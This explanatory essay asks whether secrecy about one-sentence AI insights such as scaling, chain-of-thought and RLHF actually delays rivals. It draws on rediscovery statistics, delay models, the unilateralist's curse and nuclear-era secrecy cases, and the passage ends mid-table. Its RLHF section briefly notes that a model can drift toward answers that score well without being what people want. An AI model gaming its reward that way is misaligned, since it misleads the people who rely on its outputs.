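# Does it make sense to keep a simple AI insight secret?

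## What is a single-idea insight, and what can be kept secret about it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced partly through ideas that fit in a sentence, such as making the model bigger, having it write out its steps, or training it on human preferences. Whoever finds such an idea first, usually a researcher at a company or a university, has to decide whether to publish it. They might keep it secret because a rival could profit from it, or because it would hasten AI systems that nobody yet knows how to control. In either case, secrecy helps only if it keeps other people from using the idea for long enough to matter. That is doubtful for a one-sentence idea, because it is easy to repeat in conversation and someone else could soon think of it independently.

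An insight that fits in one sentence may still be very valuable to whoever has it first. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of $2^{12/8}$, or about 2.8, each year. Much of the gain came from fiddly engineering, but the RAND team found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at the team's 2025 workshop thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

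### Short ideas and long ones

A single-idea insight is a discovery whose essential content fits in a sentence or a few lines of code, so someone who already knows the field can understand it just by hearing it. Other discoveries consist of thousands of details. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a complete training pipeline, the chain of programs that turns raw data into a finished model, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Nobody can memorize all of that, so a thief has to copy the files. Other things being equal, a smaller insight is harder to secure because one person can remember it and take it with them when they leave.

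A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), published by an AI company that worked on safety, calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 74 percent. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, which colleagues who share a workplace and its habits probably don't, but it roughly shows how quickly the odds worsen.

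An idea can go unnoticed for years and still look trivial once someone explains it. Nonlinear, a group that helps start projects aimed at the long-term future, collected summaries of writing on dangerous information. One argument in the collection is that the first conceptual step toward a misuse may be harder than every practical step after it.

A simple idea can still be hard to use. An idea is resource-limited when many people could understand it but few can use it, because using it takes money, data, skilled staff or computing power ("compute"). As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a stolen training method is worth little to someone who lacks the means to carry it out, although that person could sell it to someone who has them. The limit is a matter of degree and changes over time. A computation that only three companies can afford this year may be affordable for thirty in a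 few years.

### Scaling, chain-of-thought and RLHF

All three ideas concern language models, which are programs that predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a text. Each model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Training means running the model on a lot of text and repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve the predictions.

Scaling is improving a model mainly by using more parameters, data and compute, with no need for a cleverer design. It became more than a hunch with the discovery of scaling laws, regular curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same fraction. A laboratory can therefore train a few small models cheaply, draw the curve, and forecast a large model's error before paying to train it. Scaling is about as resource-limited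 as an idea can be, because it can be explained in a sentence but using it may require a very expensive training run.

Chain-of-thought means having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose the question is how many bottles remain from 17 crates of 24 after 30 break. A model that has to answer at once must do the whole calculation in one go. If it first writes "17 × 24 = 408", it can use that text as it continues, and only a subtraction is left. The model's parameters don't change, and sometimes adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step" to the question is enough. Anyone with access to a capable model can try this in a minute, so the idea in its simplest form is hardly resource-limited. It drew on an overhang, a gap between what existing models and hardware could do and what people had so far got them to do. Developers later added reasoning training,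 which does take serious compute. It uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to reward a model for chains of thought that end in correct answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns from those choices to predict which answers people will like. The language model then produces many answers, the second model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This takes little compute compared with the original training, but it requires human judgements and staff who can keep the process stable, since the model can drift toward answers that score well but that people don't like.

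### Four things to withhold

Someone who makes a discovery can keep at least four things secret: the fact that something works, the idea behind it, the recipe (the details needed to make the idea work in practice), and the finished product. People often talk as if these were one thing.

Suppose a baker discovers that a very wet dough, left to stand overnight, makes good bread without kneading. The fact is that good bread can be made without kneading. The idea is to let the dough stand for a long time instead of kneading it. The recipe gives the weight of flour and water, the hours and the oven temperature, and the product is the loaf. The baker can sell loaves without mentioning that nobody kneaded them. Or the baker can boast about it but refuse to explain, which makes the fact public and keeps the idea secret. An interview might reveal the idea but not the quantities, and a cookbook might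 print the quantities for people who will never taste the baker's own bread. If an old household manual already lists overnight dough among a hundred tips that nobody has tried, the idea has been public for decades, but only the baker knows that it works.

For an AI laboratory, the recipe is settings, data and code, and the finished product is a model's weights, the file of parameters that training produces. Someone who steals the weights can run the model right away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone who had learned the core of RLHF before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

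In practice, laboratories do disclose some layers and keep others secret. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld their methods.

Revealing one layer can reveal another, though. Selling a product shows that it works, and sometimes reveals the idea too. Some training tricks leave no visible trace in a model's behaviour, whereas outsiders could easily notice the concept of a reasoning model and work out how to build one. A single-idea insight is especially easy to guess once people know that it works. A good baker who learns that a loaf took no kneading will probably have a decent guess at the method within days. Protecting the idea may therefore require hiding the fact that it works, which may mean not selling the product.

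### Which hazard a simple idea poses

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. AI safety researchers shorten the term to infohazard, and an organisation's infohazard policy sets out which findings its people may share, and with whom. Bostrom left open how common and how serious such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so anyone who labels an idea an infohazard still has to argue for hiding it.

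Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form in which the information is passed on. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all that "a suitably prepared developer requires". "Suitably prepared" limits the claim to developers for whom resources are not the obstacle. Bostrom adds that showing something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it. In that case the hazard lies in the fact that it can be done, as with the baker's boast.

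An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an already available idea or data causes harm. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among countless methods, and pointing out a potent one shortens the search. Nonlinear cites the poisoning of capsules of Tylenol, an American painkiller. The crime had long been feasible, and a run of cases came after the method was publicized.

A trivial idea is hardly a data hazard, since it contains almost no data, although the recipe for making it work can be one. It is an idea hazard as long as the people one worries about have not thought of it. Once they have, or once it has appeared in a paper that few have read, the remaining secret is that it deserves a large budget, and revealing that is an attention hazard. With scaling, for example, a bigger model was already easy to imagine, and the valuable news was that building one would be worthwhile.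 Conjecture likewise counted as infohazardous both a new technique for faster training and the news that the company was using a technique already in the literature.

Secrecy can itself attract attention, because an adversary who notices an effort to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Such attention is a bigger problem for simple ideas than for complicated ones. A rival who learns that a laboratory is guarding one sentence about, say, training data has a short list of sentences to try, whereas a rival who learns of a secret 40,000-line pipeline still has to write it.

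### Counterfactual delay

Diffusion is the spread of an idea, or of the ability to use it, beyond its first holders. It can happen through publication, a leak, or independent rediscovery, where someone else reaches the idea without being told. To judge how secrecy affected diffusion, one needs to know the counterfactual delay, which is how much later others used the idea than they would have if its holders had published it.

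That is a different quantity from the time between a discovery and its spread. Let $P$ be the date on which the discoverers could have published, $S$ the date on which others get the idea despite the silence, by leak or rediscovery, and $R$ the date by which those others have the resources to use it. They can start only when they have both the idea and the resources, so

$$\text{delay} = \max(S, R) - \max(P, R).$$

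Suppose a laboratory finds an idea in January 2020 and keeps it secret. A rival rediscovers it in July 2021 but cannot afford to use it until January 2023. The rival starts three years after the laboratory found the idea, but secrecy caused none of that delay, because the rival could not have started sooner even if it had known the idea. If the rival had rediscovered the idea in January 2024 instead, the gap would be four years, and secrecy would account for one of them. If the rival had had enough money from the start, secrecy would have delayed it by eighteen months, until the rediscovery in July 2021. Keeping a resource-limited idea secret therefore delays a rival only if the secret lasts beyond the date when the rival can afford to use the idea.

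The formula's weakness is that $R$ is not fixed. Companies raise money and buy chips because they have seen something work. If publication in 2020 would have persuaded the rival's investors to pay a year earlier, $R$ would have been January 2022 with the paper and January 2023 without it. Secrecy would then have delayed the rival by a year by hiding the fact that the idea worked, even though the idea itself was no longer exclusive after July 2021.

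Some discoveries have taken many years to spread, both with and without secrecy. Gregor Mendel published the laws of inheritance in 1866, but most biologists ignored them until several scientists rediscovered them around 1900. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor cites Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who kept his technique for making the best early microscope lenses secret. Others generally could not match his magnification until many years later. Secrecy may have contributed to the delay, but grinding tiny lenses was also difficult, so the gap alone doesn't show how many years a published manual would have saved. The same discussion opens with the point that a discovery probably changed little if someone else would soon have made it.

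Recent AI cases have the same ambiguity. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck counts about ten months, from November 2023 to September 2024, during which OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, to itself. That is the gap, but the delay depends on when rivals would have had such models if OpenAI had explained the method in November 2023, which no one observed. The company keeping the secret may also misjudge the delay. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew. The delay can also differ between groups. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" result, about how to divide a training budget between model size and data, before Google's laboratory DeepMind published it. If DeepMind had not published, it would have kept the result from university researchers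 and smaller companies, but not from the two rivals that could best afford to act on it.

### Profit and safety

Most secrecy in AI is commercial and has nothing to do with danger. Exclusive knowledge is central to many firms' business, as Bostrom observes, and they protect it with non-disclosure agreements, physical security and pay schemes that discourage people from leaving. Trade secret law also helps, though less with simple ideas. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a trade secret must not be generally known, must have economic value for that reason, and must be protected by reasonable precautions. Information that outsiders can readily ascertain does not qualify. A one-sentence idea may well fail this test, but firms often claim protection anyway because nobody can check the claim without seeing the secret.

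A researcher who never hears of an idea is equally ignorant whether it was kept secret for profit or for public safety, so commercial secrets can serve as evidence about what secrecy for safety would achieve. The motive does affect which layer to hide. A company that wants customers has to show that its product works, so it advertises that fact and hides the idea and the recipe. A laboratory worried about a race would want to hide the fact first, and would have to give up the sales.

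## How much delay can silence buy?

The delay caused by secrecy depends on when others would get the idea anyway, which nobody knows in advance. The holder can at best guess how often such ideas turn up elsewhere. A small model converts that guess into an average delay. Its inputs are invented for illustration, but it shows which ones matter.

### A model of the delay

A rival will have the resources to use the idea $R$ years after the day the discoverers could have published it. From that day on, outsiders rediscover it at a combined rate of $L$ per year, so $L = 0.2$ means one rediscovery every five years on average. In this model, whoever rediscovers the idea first either is the rival or tells the rival, so the first rediscovery ends the secret. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, calls it "counterfactual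 possession" when a would-be attacker gets the knowledge even without publication. $L$ measures how fast that happens.

If the rate is constant, the chance that the idea is still secret after $t$ years is $e^{-Lt}$. (Split the $t$ years into $n$ short stretches. The chance of no rediscovery in one stretch is about $1 - Lt/n$, so the chance of none at all is about $(1 - Lt/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-Lt}$ as the stretches get shorter.) Suppose that the rival's resources arrive after $R$ years whatever happens. Only secrecy that lasts beyond that date then counts as delay. The average delay is therefore the chance that the secret still holds, added up over every moment after $R$:

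$$\int_R^\infty e^{-Lt}\,dt = \frac{e^{-LR}}{L}.$$

The factor $e^{-LR}$ is the chance that the secret lasts until the rival has the resources to use it, and $1/L$ is the average time it lasts after that.

With $L = 1$ and a rival who is ready now ($R = 0$), silence delays the rival by a year on average. If the same rival needs two years to find the money, the average delay is about seven weeks. That average is a bit misleading, because in 86 percent of cases somebody rediscovers the idea before the rival can pay for it, and silence achieves nothing. In the other 14 percent, silence delays the rival by a year on average. With $L = 0.2$ and $R = 2$, the average delay is about 3.4 years. Cutting $L$ to a fifth makes the delay 25 times as long, because at a lower rate of rediscovery the secret is more likely to survive the first two years and lasts longer after that.

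The transistor is an example of a very large $R$. When Bell Labs went to patent it in 1948, it found that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926. Brian Potter notes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) that a working device was almost certainly impossible with the materials of the 1920s. Lilienfeld probably wouldn't have delayed anyone by keeping his idea secret.

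### When the resources wait for the idea

Now suppose that nobody gathers the resources until they believe the idea. If the discoverers publish, the rival starts gathering them at once and is ready after $R$ years. If they keep quiet, the rival starts only when it rediscovers the idea, at time $S$, and is ready at $S + R$. Silence therefore delays the rival by $S$, which averages $1/L$ regardless of $R$. The average delay in the earlier examples rises from seven weeks to a year, and from 3.4 years to five.

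In the first version, an expensive idea is hardly worth hiding unless outsiders are very unlikely to find it, while in the second it is as worth hiding as a cheap one. Scaling is the obvious candidate for the second version. Most real rivals are probably somewhere in between, because chips get cheaper regardless and companies buy them for other reasons, but someone still has to persuade the company to spend a large part of its budget on one training run.

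Both versions assume that publication would have convinced people immediately, which is optimistic. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) pointed out that scientists have often overlooked published findings until someone rediscovered them. If the rival would have ignored the paper, withholding it delays the rival less than the model implies.

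### Leaks and hints

$L$ has to include leaks as well as rediscoveries. If 100 people hold the secret and each has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking it, they add about 1 to $L$. For the idea with $L = 0.2$ and $R = 2$, that raises $L$ to 1.2 and cuts the average delay from 3.4 years to four weeks. If the rival starts gathering resources only once it believes the idea, the average delay falls from five years to ten months. So for an idea that outsiders would rarely find on their own, the delay depends mostly on how many people know it and how discreet they are.

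Knowing that something is possible multiplies the rate of rediscovery, because more people search, they search in the right area, and they don't give up after the first failure. For example, Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanizing rubber, but according to Potter, Hancock apparently began only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber and reverse-engineering it. If a product launch multiplies the rate by five, an $L$ of 0.2 becomes 1, and with $R = 2$ the delay shrinks from 3.4 years to seven weeks. The factor of five is a guess, and nobody has measured it for AI ideas.

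### How often people rediscover ideas

The answer depends heavily on $L$, which sociologists have been gathering evidence about for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. By 1961 Merton had gathered 264 such "multiples" and argued that every discovery is potentially a multiple, so the ones made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Merton also used an example of silence to support this argument. Many findings of the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish were still unknown after his death, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that other people made the same discoveries again.

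Such lists can't show how often independent discovery happens, because their compilers were looking for cases of it. Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, that they show only that it is possible. Merton saw a related problem, which is that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Independent discovery can also be undercounted, because once somebody publishes, the people most capable of finding the idea independently read about it and stop looking. A discovery with one discoverer may have been days away from having two. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", which is fair because hardly any evidence could refute it.

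Clancy therefore looks at studies that start from a whole population of research projects. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database before publication, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. If 2 to 3 percent is also the yearly chance that somebody else publishes a given idea, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. The model's $L$ is then 0.02 to 0.03 and the average wait is 33 to 50 years, so silence would be very effective.

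But those are average ideas, and people worry about keeping important ones secret. More important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. For an important paper, Clancy supposes a 10 percent chance each year that someone else finds the idea, which leaves a 12 percent chance that nobody finds it in 20 years. Even at that rate, silence would delay a rival who is two years from having the money by nearly eight years on average.

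The rate seems to be higher still for the most famous inventions. Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list and searched the history of each for other inventors. In 105 cases somebody else had described a workable version or made a serious attempt at one, and in 72 cases somebody else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. These counts depend on judgements about who had heard of whose work, and they don't give a yearly rate, but 72 out of about 190 is roughly 38 percent, far more than 2 or 3 percent.

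None of these studies examines what happens when a discovery stays hidden, but wars offer closer evidence. After the First World War broke out, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent. According to a study that Clancy describes, the titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike with every year of war. This suggests that the two sides did not simply go on finding the same things separately, though different war work may explain part of the change. The Cold War produced longer delays. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve a problem and was stuck for 20 years, until Soviet mathematicians, who had done a lot of work on such problems, became easier to reach.

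Some simple inventions arrived very late even though nobody was keeping them secret. For the essay *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter had the AI model Claude estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible. Thirty of them came more than a century late on average, and eight came more than a thousand years late. Some of the thirty are less striking than they look, because the early version was useless (the first ballpoint pen hardly wrote) or because nobody needed the invention yet. The safety pin, though, seems to have been useful and feasible long before anyone thought of it. Of the thirty, 29 date from before 1900. Of the 60 later inventions, three quarters appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward to make. The dates are an AI's best guesses, as Potter says, and a list of inventions necessarily leaves out whatever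 nobody has thought of yet.

Clancy's explanation for such gaps is that few people look for ideas whose importance is clear only afterwards, so those ideas are the most likely to go missing. This matters for single-idea insights because, although thinking of one may take a minute, $L$ counts only the people who also take it seriously enough to try it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 LessWrong post by authors at Conjecture, similarly argues that few machine learning researchers were working at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, so an idea that seemed obvious to its discoverer was not necessarily obvious to anyone else. If that is right, $L$, the sum of all researchers' individual chances, was low when the field was small and has risen as more people joined.

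Statistical evidence also suggests that some ideas have a far higher $L$ than others. If every discovery had the same rate, the number of independent discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are extremely rare. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched a database of 40 million journal articles for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier work. They found far more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce, and the same long tail in Merton's list, a later list of 1,434 multiples and the protein data. Displacing the same paper is a looser test than having the same idea, but the agreement across four datasets is hard to dismiss.

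This matters more than the average does to somebody deciding whether to keep an idea quiet. Suppose they think $L$ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2. With $R = 2$ and resources that arrive regardless, the expected delay is about 21 months, nearly all of it from the possibility that $L$ is 0.2. Somebody who thinks rediscovery is probably imminent may still have a reason to keep quiet, because silence could delay it a lot if it is not imminent. That case also becomes more likely as years pass without a rediscovery.

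### One publisher is enough

The model assumes that the first rediscovery ends the secret. The second discoverer may be just as worried as the first and keep quiet too, but a shared wish to do good may not be enough to protect the secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose several people can each take some step, such as publishing an idea, and each will take it only if it seems good for the world. Each estimates its value with some error. If the step is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one of them is too optimistic about it. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

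If each of $N$ people independently has a chance $p$ of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

In the paper's example, the true value is −1 and people's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. This makes $p$ about 16 percent, so one person acting alone is fairly safe. The chance that somebody goes ahead rises to about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. For a secret with $L = 1$, three more groups make the discovery in about three years. By then the chance that everyone stays silent is about 50 percent, even if they all mean well.

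A historical example in the paper is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, did, believing that a few "could do little harm".

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They might pool what they know, leave the decision to an institution, or hold a vote. Pooling knowledge is awkward for a dangerous idea, because consulting others about whether to reveal it may mean revealing it. Without contacting anyone, each person can also imagine how a majority of those able to act would vote and abide by that, or set a higher bar for acting. In one of their models, the bar rises from 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two people to 1 with four. Someone with a secret idea would still have to guess how many others have found it,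 which brings back the uncertainty about $L$.

The formula is easy to over-apply. It assumes independent errors, but people who read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that exactly one of them decides to publish. It also assumes that publishing is harmful, which is usually what people disagree about. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done well historically, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, builds on that concession, arguing that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold dissenters back, and that a general rule of deference would hold them back further. The reply makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where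 the harm is widely understood. That exception is little help in deciding about AI ideas, because the size of their harm is disputed.

A commenter on the reply points out another limit, that the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good. Many AI researchers publish for credit, and companies publish to attract staff or customers, so ideas get out more often than the formula suggests, even if nobody misjudges anything. It is therefore roughly right to treat the first rediscovery as the end of the secret, unless the rediscoverer is a company that wants to keep the idea for itself.

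### Do small early advances compound?

The delay discussed so far is in a rival's use of one idea. People who keep secrets for safety usually want to postpone something further off, such as an AI system that nobody can control, and a small delay now might grow into a large one by then. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes this argument in reply to researchers who think it does little harm to advance AI capabilities if others would soon have done the same work. It argues that progress often looks exponential until a line of research is exhausted, so even a slight early boost can bring catastrophe much closer. Its graph shows a curve raised slightly at an early stage reaching the fatal level well before the original curve.

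Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, replied in the comments that the lift in the graph was not small, since it equalled the progress that everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Shah also argued that compounding makes no difference if capability $C$ grows exponentially ($dC/dt = kC$). In that case, an idea shortens timelines by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make an equal advance. If capability doubles every year, the field would take $\log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32$ years to match an idea that improves capability by 25 percent, so the idea brings every later milestone forward by just under four months, regardless of how far away it was.

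One of the post's authors answered with an example about money. A discovery that brings an extra $2 billion of investment into AI now, compounding at 20 percent a year, is worth about $12.4 billion after ten years, which is more than the same discovery made later. The arithmetic is right, but it measures the lead in dollars, while the graph was about dates. At 20 percent a year, the rest of the field has also grown sixfold, so the lead is no larger in proportion and takes no longer to close. Shah asked why the discovery should be worth the same amount now as later. If it instead adds a fixed percentage, the total after ten years is the same whether the discovery came in the first year or the ninth.

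Another commenter thought the compounding claim might hold under a hyperbolic model, in which growth accelerates so sharply (for instance $dC/dt = kC^2$) that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Early advances matter more in such a model. A 25 percent improvement brings that date four years closer if it is 20 years away, but only about five months closer if it is two years away. However, at the 20-year point, the field would have taken exactly four years to make that improvement anyway. Shah's rule holds in any model where the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, because a jump puts the field where it would have been later, and progress then follows the same course.

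An advance can shift later milestones by more than its own length only if it changes something besides the current level. An impressive early result might attract investors and researchers who would otherwise never have come, and they might raise the growth rate $k$. In that case the lead lengthens year after year, and Conjecture's argument is correct. This is possible in AI, where money has followed demonstrations, but it is a claim about what investors would otherwise have done, and drawing an exponential curve does not support it.

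Rediscovery limits the effect in any case. Suppose an idea makes the growth rate a fifth higher, and secrecy keeps it from the field for one year. After that year the field grows at the faster rate just as it would have done with early publication, and it reaches every later milestone two months late. More generally, if an idea raises the rate from $k$ to $k'$ and secrecy holds it back for $D$ years, later milestones slip by

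$$D\left(1 - \frac{k}{k'}\right),$$

which is always less than $D$. If the idea is a one-off improvement that leaves the growth rate alone, milestones that fall after the rediscovery do not slip at all, because the field has caught up by then.

The post also argues, without relying on compounding, that small advances add up if every safety researcher reasons that one hardly matters. Shah's rule is compatible with this argument. Suppose twelve advances each bring a dangerous system a month closer, and nobody else would have made them. Together they bring it a year closer, and withholding one of them postpones it by a month.

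## How long did single-idea secrets last in nuclear physics and cryptography?

Nuclear physics and cryptography offer evidence of how long an idea stays secret when its holders try to hide it, which lists of simultaneous inventions can't show. In both fields, people deliberately kept single ideas to themselves while others had reasons to look for them, and historians later learned most of the dates. An outsider who had the idea often needed years more to build anything with it, so the date an outsider had the idea has to be kept separate from the date they built something with it.

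### Szilard's campaign of 1939

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a particle breaks up a nucleus and frees two more particles, which can break up two more nuclei, and so on. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the physicists' letters and on interviews, reports that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. Hardly anyone else pursued the idea for five years, probably less because the patent was secret than because nobody knew of an element that could sustain a chain reaction.

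In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Physicists then needed to know whether a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, and how many. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about possibly withholding results. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy.

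In March the Paris and New York groups both found the neutrons. Weart believes nobody else was doing this kind of experiment, yet the two groups finished within weeks of each other. The work was also cheap. Szilard paid for his share with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy profile.

Szilard and a few friends then tried to stop publication. The Columbia group asked *Physical Review* to hold its papers. The journal's editor, a group in Washington and, with more doubts, Niels Bohr joined the plan, while Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain. But the French had already published their first result, and in early April Joliot cabled that "my opinion is to publish now". According to Weart, the French group refused for several reasons. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only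 two refugees were promoting. They feared losing priority, and with it the money for research on nuclear power, and they expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. A garbled news report also made them think that Americans had already announced the discovery. The US government's official history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that an American had sent to *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

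On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was especially encouraging because it was too high (the true value is about 2.5). Weart credits the estimate with prompting George Thomson to warn the British government and three German physicists to write to theirs. Szilard had feared that publication would interest governments in this way. If the French had kept quiet, the German letters might have come later, but probably not much later, since physicists everywhere knew about fission and the neutron question was the obvious next one. Weart thinks the secrecy campaign had a better chance than this suggests, and that it came "within an inch of success".

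### Graphite and plutonium

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly carried on. Szilard calculated that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work. He completed a paper on this in February 1940 and asked *Physical Review* to hold it back.

Such a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured carbon's neutron absorption and found that it was extremely small. The finding can be stated in one sentence: graphite, a common form of carbon, works as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually made the same request.

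German physicists made their own measurements later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Soviet physicists also neglected carbon at first, and so did the British, who followed the French refugees in preferring heavy water.

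Other historians are less sure. In 1941 the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle showed that traces of boron or cadmium in carbon could have spoiled the measurement. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German army officials knew this and still preferred heavy water, because purifying enough graphite looked more expensive. If so, the silence protected the finding for about a year, and after that the choice depended on cost. The silence may well have delayed the German reactor project, but it is harder to argue that it prevented a German bomb. The army lost interest in 1942, when Germany would still have had to build an industry that cost the United States about two billion dollars.

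Another secret of 1940 lasted about two months. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons would turn the common form of uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, and that this element would undergo fission. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process without seeing the connection. By July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist in the German project, had reached much the same conclusion as Turner and reported it to the army. Germany could not use the idea because it never had a working reactor in which to make the element.

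The Berkeley paper caused protests from as far away as Britain. Within weeks Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Weart points out that physicists ran this censorship without government involvement, well before the United States entered the war.

### What Flerov read in the silence

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. A response from American physicists was to be expected. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, relays a recollection by the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin that the lack of any response gave the Soviets a clue.

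In 1942 Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend building one. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short profile of Flerov, adds that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. The censors had hidden the results, but anyone who used to read the field's papers could see that they had stopped appearing.

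Historians disagree about how much Flerov's letter achieved. A year earlier, Maslov (1941) had already urged military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies had also obtained a British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Flerov's letter may have mattered mainly because it agreed with what the spies were reporting.

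The Soviet Union therefore had the central idea by 1941 at the latest, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949. Finding uranium, building reactors and separating plutonium took up most of the last four of those years. Espionage helped more with the design than with the idea. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, passed on details of the American design, and the Soviet team copied it for its first test. Historians commonly estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The United States could no longer delay the Soviet bomb by keeping the idea secret, though it could have done so by keeping the design secret.

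### The hydrogen bomb

Several countries had the industry to build a hydrogen bomb before they had the idea of using the explosion of a fission bomb to ignite a separate charge of fusion fuel. American physicists had wanted a fusion bomb since 1942, but their earlier approach did not work. In early 1951, Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found the approach that worked.

| Country | First fission test | Has the idea | First full-scale test |
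|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | March 1951 | November 1952 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | spring 1954 | November 1955 |
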